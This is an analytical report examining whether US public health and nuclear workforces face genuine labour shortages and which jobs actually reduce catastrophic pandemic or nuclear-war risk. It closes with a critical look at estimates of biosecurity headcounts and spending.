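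Pay would explain much of the difficulty. Jordan puts median pay for data scientists at $113,000, using 2024 figures, which is far more than state governments typically pay epidemiologists. A state that offers $85,000 for work that pays $113,000 elsewhere will struggle to hire, and more graduates would help only if enough of them would accept the lower salary.

In early 2024, state health departments faced a tight market for epidemiologists, especially those with data skills, but the evidence does not establish a general market shortage. Local departments are harder to judge. In each of 2018 and 2019, about 64 per cent of them filled no new posts, according to *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover*. They may have found nobody suitable, but many are very small and may have had no new posts to fill.

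### How a field can need 80,000 workers and cut jobs

*Staffing Up* estimated how much work health departments should be doing, but their budgets determine how many people they employ, and much of that money is federal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, directs about 80 per cent of its domestic funding to state and local partners, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. In 2024, federal money covered an average of 84 per cent of what states spent on epidemiology staff. More than a quarter of state epidemiologists depended on a single CDC programme, Epidemiology and Laboratory Capacity.

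Much of this money was temporary. The Big Cities Health Coalition reported in 2024 that big-city departments expected to lose 440 epidemiologists, or 24 per cent of the total, as pandemic funding ended. These were largely the same departments that said they needed 755 more epidemiologists. State and local health departments also lost more than 40,000 posts after the 2007–2009 recession, according to the de Beaumont Foundation.

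In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced 10,000 layoffs at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC. Buyouts and firings had already removed another 10,000 jobs, according to *So Much for Saving the Planet* (Lanahan, 2025). Gratas (2026) reported for Georgia's public broadcaster that the CDC had dismissed between a quarter and a third of its employees by the end of the year.

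In the same month, HHS cancelled nearly 700 CDC grants worth about $11 billion. It said the money was for COVID-19 and that the pandemic was over. The Durango Herald reported that most of the cuts were in areas that mattered for current threats, including epidemiology, laboratory capacity and immunisation.

Job and funding losses varied by state. Utah lost about $98 million in grants and planned to lay off at least 69 state and local health workers, according to Route Fifty's *Cuts to federal health agency raise concerns about state and local impacts* (2025). Arkansas cut 15 posts, and Arizona lost $190 million, much of it from county agencies. A KFF Health News analysis on Truthdig found that Democratic-led states fought the cancellations in court and recovered money, while Republican-led states suffered large losses.

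Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that contractors made up at least 43 per cent of the Virginia health department's full-time workforce in 2021, and that their jobs usually end when federal grant money expires. States may be unable to pay these workers themselves. In CIDRAP's *State, local public health officials grapple with fallout from funding, job cuts*, Brooke Cunningham, who runs Minnesota's health department, says that "States do not have the resources."

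The invented county health department from earlier had 100 staff, money for 103 posts and a stated need for 180. Suppose a federal grant that pays for ten of the funded posts ends. The budget now covers 93 posts, so the department cancels its three vacancies and lays off seven people. Its need-based gap grows from 80 to 87, and an advocate could truthfully say that the department is further than before from the staff it needs. But a new graduate who wants to work there would find no vacancies, and would be competing for jobs elsewhere with the seven experienced people who were laid off.

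According to Jordan, by spring 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, had reported only 35 openings across HHS that year. Jordan adds that state and local departments offered more opportunities and that a CDC fellowship programme for students and recent graduates had returned. Other routes for beginners had narrowed. According to Scientific American's *Trump's CDC Firings Will Gut Public Health*, CDC firings affected an associate programme that had placed three people in the health department of Long Beach, California.

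The administration proposed cutting a further $3.6 billion from the CDC's budget for 2026. George Washington University (2025) estimated that this would eliminate about 42,000 jobs nationwide, roughly a third of them outside public health. That figure comes from an economic model of a proposal, so it should not be added to the layoffs that have already happened.

CSTE counted vacancies before all these cuts. Many experienced people have lost their jobs, which suggests that beginners will have a worse chance of getting a public health post in late 2026 than they had in 2024. Informatics and low-paying rural departments may still have unfilled funded posts, but the evidence since 2025 does not establish a general shortage in the job market.

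### Recruitment in Europe

European countries report similar shortages of money and qualified applicants. ECDC (2025), the European Union's disease control agency, surveyed the 30 EU and European Economic Area countries about their infectious disease staff, and 21 replied. Eleven had generally been able to recruit at national level over the previous three years, eight had not, and two were undecided. Twelve named hiring freezes caused by insufficient funding as a major problem, ten named inadequate pay, and nine named a lack of qualified applicants.

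All 21 countries took on extra staff during the pandemic, and 13 of them kept none afterwards. The replies about regional and local levels were more consistent with a market shortage. Of the 17 countries that answered, seven had been able to recruit and seven had not, and slightly more called a lack of qualified applicants a major problem than called hiring freezes one. ECDC relied on countries' own assessments and found their staff numbers too incomplete to compare well, so the survey is better evidence about the causes of hiring problems than about their size.

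### Nuclear engineers

American universities awarded 454 bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering in 2022, 25 per cent fewer than in 2012, according to the *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey* by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE). Four of the 35 programmes gave no degree data, which may have lowered the 2022 total a little. The fall may point to a shortage, but ORISE lists no later survey, so it is not clear whether the recent enthusiasm for nuclear power has brought students back.

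The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nuclear Engineers* projects about 800 openings a year up to 2035, including those created when someone retires or moves to another occupation. The gap between these openings and the 454 graduates could overstate or understate the shortage. People with degrees in related fields can fill these jobs, as can people who arrive with master's degrees or doctorates or from the military, while some of the 454 will take jobs elsewhere.

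The bureau counted 16,600 nuclear engineers in 2025 and expects only about 100 more by 2035, because it foresees little construction of new plants. The build-out forecasts are based on much more construction, but only 21 per cent of nuclear engineers worked in nuclear power generation in 2025. Research and development companies employed another 20 per cent, the federal government 17 per cent and engineering services firms 15 per cent.

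Rising pay is a better sign of a shortage than high pay, which can last for decades without one. The median pay of nuclear engineers is $133,970, against $108,620 for all engineers. It was $120,380 in May 2021, according to Truity's *Nuclear Engineer*, so it rose by 11 per cent in four years, while prices rose by 16 per cent in the first three of those years alone. The median rose by 18 per cent in the federal government but fell by 3 per cent in research and development. Comparing pay with prices is a rougher check than comparing it with the pay of other workers, which may also have lagged behind prices. Still, if demand had held up while the number of new graduates fell by a quarter, employers would probably have had to raise pay by more than this.

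The American Nuclear Society surveyed the field from 1 to 14 October 2025 and received 899 replies. About 17 per cent of respondents were retired and 7 per cent were students. Nuclear News' *Highlights from the 2025 ANS State of the Nuclear Workforce survey* (2026) reports widespread optimism. Sixty-eight per cent thought workforce prospects in building small nuclear plants were better than ten years earlier, though 29 per cent thought prospects in building large ones were worse. The published highlights cover opinions about the sector's future and don't include the number of vacancies or how long employers take to fill them.

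An occupation with no general shortage can still be short of people in one specialty. In the first quarter of 2013, unemployment among American electrical engineers jumped to 6.5 per cent. At around the same time, a recruiting manager at a government research institute could not find enough electrical engineers with doctorates. The institute could hire only US citizens, so many of the people looking for work may not have been eligible. A large government contractor had the same problem finding nuclear engineers with doctorates, although it needed only about a dozen.

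The wider market for scientists and engineers was just as uneven. Defense Department representatives told a National Academy of Sciences committee that they saw no general crisis, yet 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other technical staff had been open for 90 days or more. Biology had too many people for the academic jobs available. In 2010 fewer than 8 per cent of new life-science PhDs found a tenure-track post within three years. Biologists could not have filled the engineering vacancies, so combined figures for the two fields would have hidden both problems.

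Pay data up to May 2025 show no sign of a market shortage of nuclear engineers as a whole. A firmer conclusion would require data on how many funded vacancies there are and how long they stay open, which neither the bureau's projections nor the society's survey includes. There may well be a small shortage of US citizens with doctorates or security clearances, as there was in the early 2010s.

### Reactor operators, technicians and construction trades

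Most people in the nuclear industry are not nuclear engineers. The sector employed 67,900 people in 2024, almost unchanged from 68,008 in 2023. The U.S. Department of Energy's *3 Workforce Trends in Nuclear Energy in 2025* (2025) says that 85 per cent of these jobs were in electricity generation and that many of the best-paid jobs do not require a four-year degree. It gives median pay of $122,610 for reactor operators and $104,240 for nuclear technicians, not far below the $127,520 for nuclear engineers.

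The department's survey of employers is the best evidence of a market shortage in the sector. Among manufacturers that supply nuclear power generation, 63 per cent said that hiring was "very difficult", more than in any other kind of electricity generation. Over 80 per cent of employers in construction, manufacturing, utilities and other nuclear businesses reported at least some difficulty hiring, but this is weaker evidence because it could include employers who had trouble filling only one post.

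These complaints came in a year when total employment did not grow. Employers may have been unable to find the people they wanted, or they may have had few new posts and found it hard to replace staff who left. The survey groups employers by industry, so it does not show whether a manufacturer was looking for welders, machinists or engineers. Retirements alone would not create an unusual demand for workers. According to figures that ORISE quotes, 17 per cent of the workforce was over 55. If all of them left over ten years, the industry would need to replace roughly 1,200 people a year.

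A market shortage of operators and skilled tradespeople is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require vacancy counts and several years of pay data for each occupation. Any shortage could grow if companies build what they have announced. In the 2030 forecast described earlier, employers would add three to four times as many tradespeople as engineers. Students who start a nuclear engineering degree because they hear that the industry needs tens of thousands of workers would be training for the smaller part of that demand.

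## What the jobs contribute against worst-case disasters

The difference between a general shortage and a shortage in catastrophe-focused work would matter much less if people in ordinary jobs did the catastrophe-focused work anyway. We can test whether a job involves such work by asking which worst-case event would become less likely or less deadly if an employer filled the job, and how.

A convincing case that a job helps against a worst-case disaster has to include the specific disaster and the steps that connect the person's daily work to it. It also has to be about the effect of adding one person to the existing workforce. A country with no epidemiologists would be in grave danger from a pandemic, but American states already employ about 5,700, and an applicant can add only one more.

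The table applies the question to seven jobs. "Pathogen-agnostic" detection looks for any disease-causing organism, including ones nobody has seen before, instead of testing for a list of known ones.

| Job | Worst-case event | Route | How the route can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| County epidemiologist | Pandemic that soon makes people ill | Notices a cluster and traces contacts | Disease spreads silently or too fast |
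| Engineer building pathogen-agnostic detection | Pandemic that spreads for months or years without symptoms | Finds the pathogen before patients fall ill | Nobody acts on the warning |
| Respirator stockpile planner | Pandemic that outruns vaccines | Gets masks to people who run power, water and food supplies | Nobody pays for the masks |
| Reactor operator | None | None | Not applicable |
| Safeguards inspector | Spread of nuclear weapons | Detects a government diverting material to bombs | Government refuses access |
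| Warhead-plant machinist | Nuclear war | Keeps warheads working, so enemies expect retaliation | New production provokes rivals |
| Nuclear crisis analyst | Nuclear war that starts by mistake | Finds ways a false alarm could lead to a launch, and proposes remedies | Officials ignore the advice |

### Why ordinary health work might be enough

Local staff are often the first to investigate an outbreak, whatever its cause. In the summer of 2026, public health workers in Michigan were tracing a large outbreak of cyclospora, a food-borne parasite. *Nurses Chase Cyclospora, Aided by Interviews, Fast-Food Receipts* (Wells, 2026) describes how the workers listened to long accounts of people's illnesses and went through fast-food orders and lettuce purchases to find the source. People with these skills could also help find the first patients in a far worse outbreak.

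Some specialists think the overlap is large. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours and published their answers anonymously. One argued that the systems that respond to small pandemics will also respond to the largest, and that failing to control a small one is the most likely way to get a large one. This expert concluded that preparation for the "Big One" should mostly consist of things that also help with smaller pandemics. Another made the practical argument that nobody can properly test a system that operates only in an extreme emergency, and that governments are reluctant to fund one that has no regular benefits to report.

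The number of contact tracers can decide whether an outbreak grows. CIDRAP's *Ebola outbreak in DR Congo approaches 7,800 cases*, a news brief from the University of Minnesota, reports that health workers were following only 85 per cent of the contacts they had identified. Suppose, using invented figures for everything else, that each patient infects two people, that tracers identify 70 per cent of them, and that following a contact stops that person from infecting anyone. If tracers follow 85 per cent of the contacts they identify, each patient leaves an average of 0.81 infected people who can still spread the disease, and the outbreak shrinks. If they have only enough staff to follow half of those contacts, the average is 1.3 and the outbreak grows.

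The same team could not contain a virus that each patient passes to six people. Even if the tracers followed everyone they identified, each patient would leave 1.8 infected people free to pass it on. To contain the virus, the team would have to find and follow more than five in six infected contacts before those contacts infected anyone else, which is very hard if people are infectious before they feel ill. Extra tracers are therefore most valuable against diseases that are only just out of control. Such an outbreak could still be terrible, and stopping it early could prevent something worse.

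### What staff could and could not do about COVID-19

COVID-19 gives some support to both sides. Scientists in Wuhan sequenced the virus within two weeks of the first cluster of patients. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought this was pretty good. A hospital with too few doctors might have taken longer to notice that cluster.

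The virus reached Seattle at the peak of flu season, and doctors assumed patients had the flu and sent them home without testing for the virus. Additional doctors would have seen the same symptoms and probably made the same assumption. A routine test that could detect an unexpected virus would have been more useful.

Staff also needed equipment they could not make themselves. The US national stockpile had too few N95 masks, the disposable kind that filter out most particles, to cover essential workers. One of the experts Franz and Alexanian interviewed considered vaccines the main factor in saving lives, and was "witheringly sceptical" of small improvements such as hiring more doctors. Another expert, in a second set of answers that Franz and Alexanian published, blamed much of the poor response on a failure to anticipate how people would behave, and wanted governments to do more to earn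 the public's trust. Local health workers might be well placed to help build that trust.

This evidence does not show how many lives a larger workforce would have saved. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare places with similar populations and policies but different numbers of staff. Even if the overlap argument is entirely right, the 80,000 missing posts would not make up a full pandemic workforce, because *Staffing Up* left out the temporary staff that a pandemic requires.

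### The mechanisms that existing work misses

In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Gregory Lewis gives three reasons why conventional biosecurity also reduces global catastrophic biological risks: most people care at least somewhat about the distant future, a global catastrophe would also be terrible for people alive now, and many measures work against both large and small events. But he thinks that existing work often overlooks risks of this size and mostly does not address the most likely ways they could arise.

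Lewis pictures each existing project as an arrow. Its length is the effort behind the project, and its direction shows how closely the project aligns with the goal of reducing global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). A project's contribution is the arrow's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the goal. A project at 60 degrees to the goal contributes half its effort, and one at 85 degrees contributes about 9 per cent. Expanding every project in proportion would help, much like buying a stock-market index, but Lewis thinks people can do better by choosing the work that matters most for GCBRs.

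Work on anthrax is a good example of biosecurity work that is poorly matched to worst-case disasters. Lewis mentions billion-dollar efforts to develop and stockpile anthrax vaccines, but one of Franz and Alexanian's experts points out that anthrax does not usually spread from person to person, which limits the damage an attack could do.

Lewis is most worried about human-made catastrophes, and leans towards thinking that deliberate misuse is more dangerous than accidents. Preventing misuse is very different from a county epidemiologist's work. When scientists built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, the virus was not on the US list of controlled pathogens, and the method was not on a well-known list of worrying experiments. Someone who designs a better way to screen DNA orders could make it harder to repeat this with a human virus, while filling every vacancy in a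 health department would not.

Lewis would generally rather people steer existing biosecurity work towards GCBRs than build a separate field, partly because existing work already has so much money and expertise. An official who decides which pathogens a national laboratory prepares for could easily pass the job-content test, even if the word "catastrophe" isn't in the job description.

### The four pillars and the people they require

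Snyder-Beattie's plan for surviving an extreme pandemic has four "pillars": protective equipment, hardened buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three allow time for the fourth. He spends most of his budget on preventing such a pandemic, and the pillars are for use if prevention fails.

The first pillar relies on elastomeric respirators, which are reusable masks made of a flexible material such as silicone. A good one lets through about one particle in a hundred, and a model without a valve filters the wearer's breath equally well. If two people both wear valveless masks, about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's. Snyder-Beattie says such a mask can last 20 years in storage and work for six months without new filters. He is fairly confident that the cost could fall to $10 per mask, which would bring the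 cost of 30 million masks for essential workers to $300 million. The masks muffle speech, though, and do not seal well over a beard.

A stockpile planner would have to decide who gets these masks, where to store them and how to deliver them within days. Snyder-Beattie wanted to hire people experienced in manufacturing, product design, silicone moulding, shipping and logistics. Two of Franz and Alexanian's experts also put better protective equipment at or near the top of their lists of neglected work. Few of the workers that health departments say they lack would have the skills to design or mass-produce such equipment.

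Hardened buildings, the second pillar, would let people take their masks off to eat and sleep. One idea is to release glycol vapour, a chemical mist similar to theatrical fog, which damages and dries out airborne pathogens. Experiments in the 1940s found that it reduced them about 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie expects closer to 30-fold in a real building, because moving air carries the vapour away. Another idea is to blow filtered air into a house so that air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. He stresses that much of this exists only on paper. The immediate vacancy is for a hands-on engineer who can test what works.

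The detection engineer in the table works on the third pillar. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, sequences the genetic material in sewage from more than 20 areas of the United States. Snyder-Beattie expected it to be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1 per cent of a population, which he admitted was "not very good". Detection at 0.1 per cent would require roughly ten times as much scanning, and would give about ten days' more warning if infections doubled every three days.

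For a disease like HIV, which typically takes eight to ten years to cause serious symptoms, even detection at 1 per cent could give years of warning. Clinics could not give the same warning by looking for sick patients, however many staff they had. The system also found that influenza C, which few laboratories test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city. This fits the argument that a system for the worst case should also be useful in ordinary years.

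Medical countermeasures are the pillar closest to existing health work, and the one where Snyder-Beattie most wants specialist knowledge. But one expert told Franz and Alexanian that producing a validated vaccine within 100 days of a new pathogen appearing would be "both extremely ambitious and extremely inadequate". A virus that spread quickly and killed most people it infected could do enormous damage in that time.

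Snyder-Beattie was recruiting for this plan when he described it. Asked whether he might be biased towards wanting people to join his own field, he replied, "Possibly." His figures for masks and vapours need independent tests. But even if some of his ideas fail, the jobs testing them are very different from those in a county health department.

### Lentzos's warning about the wrong risks

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, worries that this kind of emphasis could harm the field. In a 2019 article quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to…*, she wrote that heavy investment in one kind of risk "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". Biosecurity also covers natural disease, laboratory accidents and reckless research, and she considered global catastrophes among the least likely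 dangers. Yet Open Philanthropy's money, she wrote, was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity".

If she is right, filling a catastrophe-focused post has a drawback that the job-content test leaves out, because the new employee may be an experienced researcher who was working on a likelier danger. The person who started the forum discussion had heard a milder view from biosecurity researchers, who welcomed a new funder and took GCBRs seriously but did not think GCBRs should overwhelm everything else.

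Lentzos (2017), in *Ignore Bill Gates*, criticised Gates for turning attention to bioterrorism. A commenter in the forum discussion summarises her view: terrorists have neither the ability nor the motive to use powerful biological weapons, and talking about terrorists distracts from governments. The historical record supports her. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The same article warns that AI could make attacks easier, in which case the past would be a poor guide.

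Lewis partly agrees with Lentzos about governments. He thinks most of the danger will at first come from sophisticated actors, such as states, and will shift to less capable ones over time. The Soviet Union, for example, employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty that bans them. Lewis and Lentzos mainly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight it deserves.

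A very unlikely event can still deserve attention if it would kill enough people. An event that would kill 800 million people has the same expected death toll as one that would kill 800,000 but is a thousand times more likely. But estimates of the probability vary widely. Using models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that the risk of human extinction from biology was no more than 0.014 per cent per century, or about 11,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. On the podcast, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent per century, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

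These estimates measure slightly different things, and Lewis thinks the older models may be too low. Snyder-Beattie now also includes newer dangers such as mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Still, someone who trusts the older models and gives little weight to future generations has good reason to side with Lentzos. If the figure is 1 per cent, her case for spreading researchers more widely is much weaker.

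Some biological jobs might even increase the risk. Searching for new viruses could make a pandemic less deadly, more likely, or both. One of Franz and Alexanian's experts wants more monitoring of little-known viruses, because decades of research on coronaviruses proved useful when COVID-19 appeared. Another warns that researchers who collect samples from wild animals could bring a new virus into a city, and that most countries have no national rules for making this fieldwork safe.

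### Reactors, guards and inspectors

Reactor operators keep nuclear power stations running safely. If a station could not find enough operators, it might have to close, and the country would get its electricity elsewhere. The closure would have almost no effect on whether a government launched a nuclear missile. A reactor accident can force many thousands of people from their homes, but it is a regional disaster, and a power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb.

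Power-station operators would matter more in an extreme pandemic. Snyder-Beattie counts power-station workers among the people who would have to keep going to work, which is one reason he wants a stockpile of masks. This need is mainly a reason to protect existing operators.

Guarding and accounting for fissile material is a much stronger case of overlap. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and it is very hard for a terrorist group to make. A guard who stops someone from stealing it or a finished warhead directly helps prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

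*Securing the Future*, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, examines the people who do this work in the United States. The NNSA funded the study, and its author conducted 17 interviews and held a roundtable with 12 specialists. About 6,000 of the Air Force's 27,000 active-duty security personnel protect nuclear weapons, as do about 1,000 of the 10,000 sailors in the Navy's equivalent branch. The Navy had filled 95 per cent of that branch's posts by January 2026, and Air Force officials estimated a similar figure for their nuclear security posts.

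The Air Force achieves this by filling nuclear posts first and leaving other security posts short. An extra recruit may therefore guard nuclear weapons, but the main effect of recruiting them is probably that a gap gets filled at an ordinary base. Mid-level officers with nuclear security experience are harder to find, because the promotion system rewards varied experience and moves people to other jobs after they have trained. The Air Force also roughly estimated that modernising its nuclear forces could require up to 1,000 more security posts.

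Guards at civilian nuclear power stations mostly protect against sabotage, because fresh fuel for today's American power reactors is not enriched enough to make a bomb, and used fuel is dangerously radioactive and hard to steal. Companies developing small reactors hope to save money by employing fewer guards at each site. Participants in the Stimson Center's roundtable doubted that sites could be secured without people, and noted that the total number of guards might grow if many more reactors were built. Some were also concerned that few of these companies had put security specialists on their design teams. One specialist could contribute more than one guard, because improving a standard design could make dozens of sites safer.

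Accounting for nuclear material requires different skills. Suppose a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. Its records could be out by 8 kilograms even if nobody had stolen anything, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. More accurate measurements and more frequent checks reduce the amount that could disappear unnoticed. The agency's safeguards inspectors make similar checks on whole countries to see whether governments are diverting material from civilian use. Early discovery gives other governments more time to respond, but extra inspectors are little use in a country that refuses to let them in.

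The Stimson Center's headline figure of about 62,000 people covers much more than this work. It is for the "nuclear security enterprise", meaning the NNSA and its laboratories, plants and other sites, and includes people who design and build warheads as well as managers and administrators. A shortage across this group could equally be a shortage of guards or of machinists.

### Does staffing a warhead plant lower the risk of war?

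Supporters of deterrence think that a machinist who keeps warheads reliable helps prevent both war and the spread of nuclear weapons. Warheads age, and skilled workers have to replace their parts. If the plants fell too far behind, a rival might begin to doubt that the United States could retaliate and become more willing to attack. An ally with the same doubts might decide to build its own bomb.

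Many arms controllers accept that deterrence works but doubt that it depends on more production. If 100 warheads are ready to fire and better maintenance raises each one's chance of working from 90 to 95 per cent, the expected number that work rises from 90 to 95. It is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred by 95 nuclear explosions but not by 90. Supporters of more production reply that failures may not be independent. A hidden flaw in one type of warhead could disable every warhead of that type at once, and a country without working plants could take years to fix it.

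Arms controllers and supporters of deterrence also disagree about how rivals react. Arms controllers fear that new American warheads encourage Russia and China to build more, especially since the expiry of New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals. Larger forces on all sides could make a crisis more dangerous. Supporters of deterrence think that Russia and China would expand anyway and would see American restraint as weakness. American theorists do not even agree on whether the country is buying new weapons to win a war or to prevent one, according to a summary of an article by Jack O'Doherty in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

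A job's effect on the risk of disaster also depends on what the plant produces. Replacing a worn part in an existing warhead is less likely to alarm a rival than adding warheads to the arsenal, and both sides should welcome a change that makes accidental detonation less likely. A machinist may have little say over which work the plant does. Some potential recruits seem to have thought about this problem. The Stimson Center cites a 2022 NNSA analysis that mentions "moral dilemmas about nuclear weapons" among the obstacles to recruitment.

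Staffing figures cannot resolve this dispute. In 2020 the NNSA calculated it would need 2,369 federal employees by 2026, but its 2026 budget request was for 2,003. The agency both oversees warhead production and helps other countries secure nuclear material. Hiring the other 366 people could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on which jobs they did and which side is right about deterrence.

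A nuclear crisis analyst has a clearer aim but may have no effect. The analyst might study how one side could mistake a military exercise for an attack, and recommend that governments warn each other before large exercises. This helps only if officials adopt the idea. One of Franz and Alexanian's biosecurity experts describes writing a report and "sending it into the void" as a "massive failure mode", and the same can happen in nuclear policy. An analyst who briefs the people who run a hotline has a much better chance of influencing policy than one who publishes for other analysts.

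Ordinary staff can matter here too. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Early-warning crews are therefore another overlap, though they belong to the armed forces, not the nuclear power industry.

### Ordinary jobs as a route to later work

Catastrophe-focused organisations also recruit from the general workforce. Lewis calls careers that begin there "implicit" work on GCBRs. He thinks the best argument for them is that neighbouring fields have so much money and so many people that someone who gains influence there could redirect far more effort than they could supply alone.

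He is less enthusiastic about medicine and public health as routes into this work. Many senior decision-makers have these backgrounds, but he considers the training an inefficient use of time for someone whose main aim is to reduce GCBRs. The pool of candidates also extends well beyond the health sector. About half of Snyder-Beattie's team had no biology background, and Snyder-Beattie had studied economics. The interim head of the mask project trained as a mechanical engineer and then worked in AI safety. A factory job could prepare someone for some of these roles as well as a job in a health department would.

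Adding people to a large workforce may do little to widen specialist organisations' choice of candidates. If states hired another 100 epidemiologists, the number they employ would rise by less than 2 per cent. An organisation that recruits one or two a year would hardly notice the difference, unless the new people had rare skills or were unusually keen to move. The individuals hired could benefit more, since a first job may be the only way to gain the experience that a specialist post requires.

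The Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a group of universities and national laboratories that the NNSA sponsors, has supported 637 students since 2011. According to the Stimson Center, 306 of them went on to nuclear security jobs in government, industry or universities. This is a high proportion for a training programme, but "nuclear security" can include designing warheads as well as protecting plutonium.

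## Counts of people and money devoted to catastrophic risk

If most health and nuclear jobs do little to prevent the worst disasters, someone entering these fields needs to know how many people already work on preventing them. A few insiders have counted these people or added up the money that pays for them. Their totals are tiny compared with the 80,000 missing health posts, but they are rough and depend heavily on who does the counting.

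### People working on the worst pandemics

Chris Bakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that about 160 people worldwide have full-time jobs reducing existential risk from biology. In practice he takes "existential risk" to mean the risk that everyone dies, a much stricter test than Lewis's GCBR threshold of a tenth of humanity dying.

Bakerlee left out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and people whose work helps somewhat but isn't aimed at the problem. He included people at organisations that focus specifically on existential biological risk, even if they care more about their projects' other benefits. Under these rules, an office manager at a specialist non-profit would probably count, but a government virologist who spends half of every week on engineered viruses would not. A total in full-time equivalents would be higher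 because it would include that half-week.

Snyder-Beattie had given a lower figure less than a year earlier, in August 2025. He told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on strategies that would cover the worst-case scenarios.

If both figures are right and measure the same thing, the field grew by at least 60 per cent in under a year. Some growth is likely, since Snyder-Beattie was hiring for several projects at the time. But he was speaking in conversation about people who work on worst-case strategies, which may leave out support staff, while Bakerlee included whole organisations. Neither published a list of names, so it is impossible to separate growth from the difference in definition, and the figures are compatible with almost no growth.

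The organisers of a 2026 biodefence fellowship say that fewer than 30 people may be working on the four pillars, which they call "defence-in-depth". If they are right, their first cohort of at least 20 fellows could enlarge this group by two thirds, assuming all the fellows stayed in the field. Bakerlee thinks only about ten people work full-time on the risk from mirror bacteria.

All these estimates come from people who were trying to recruit, and a low estimate strengthens the case for recruiting. But even if Bakerlee missed two people for every one he found, the total would be 480, about a twelfth of the number of epidemiologists that US states employ.

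### The 2024 estimate of biosecurity spending

In April 2024, a researcher on contract to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about 40 hours producing the broadest estimate of spending. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* repeats the main result, that the world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. The researcher also estimated that philanthropists provide about $1 billion of this, and that about 4 per cent of their money, or roughly $40 million, goes to global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) priorities. That $40 million is about 0.03 per cent of the $130 billion total.

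The three figures rest on very different evidence, and the evidence for the $130 billion is the weakest. The researcher started from total "public health" spending of $9.8 trillion a year, which is so large that it must include ordinary medical care. Governments provided $7.7 trillion of it. The researcher assumed that governments spend about 1 per cent of that on biosecurity, then multiplied the result by 1.27 to include private spending. This gives $77 billion for governments and $98 billion in total. To reach the published figures of $100 billion and $130 billion, the assumed percentage would have to be closer to 1.3.

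The researcher also based the assumed share partly on a misreading, taking a White House request for $88 billion over five years as one year's spending. After a reader pointed this out, the researcher replaced it with an estimate of $24.3 billion for US biodefence in 2023. The researcher then described $100 billion as effectively an upper bound for governments and thought the true figure could be half that or less, so the $130 billion is better read as a ceiling. 80,000 Hours puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019.

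The philanthropic total is more reliable because it comes from foundations' grant databases and annual reports. The researcher made a low and a high estimate for each foundation. The low estimates added up to $780 million and the high ones to $1.6 billion. Most of the money came from four funders: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the vaccine coalition CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). After checking the estimates against total giving to health, the researcher settled on about $1 billion, with 70 per cent confidence that the true figure was between $500 million and $2 billion.

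To divide this money by purpose, the researcher assumed that each large funder spends equally on each of its main areas. Four funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, went wholly into the GCBR category:

| Funder | Estimated biosecurity grants per year |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million |
| Effective Giving | $10 million |
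| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.7 million |
| Founders Pledge | $1 million |

These add up to $42.7 million, so the "4 per cent" in effect measures who gave the money. A Wellcome grant for a vaccine method that would work against many viruses is not counted in the category, even though it might save millions of lives in an extreme pandemic.

Another reader noticed that the researcher had forgotten to divide each funder's money by its number of areas. Correcting this lowered the GCBR figure from $42.3 million to $37.6 million, or from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent of the total. Other categories changed more, with rapid vaccines rising from $261 million to $309 million. The researcher compared only one category, antibiotic resistance, with an outside source, and the correction moved that estimate further from the source's figure. The source put philanthropic funding for this work at $200–230 million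 a year, while the original estimate was $135 million and the corrected one was $114 million. Funders evidently don't divide their money equally, but this matters little for the GCBR category because nearly all of its money comes from funders that list a single priority.

The researcher thought the results were probably accurate to within a factor of two or three for a fixed definition of biosecurity, and to within a factor of five if the definition was also uncertain. Gregory Lewis's estimate shows how much the definition matters. According to 80,000 Hours, he once put annual spending on reducing GCBRs at about $1 billion after adjusting for quality. Most of that pays for work that has other aims but is unusually useful against GCBRs. He was in effect adding up the contributions of the arrows described earlier, and his total is about 25 times what the four specialist funders give.

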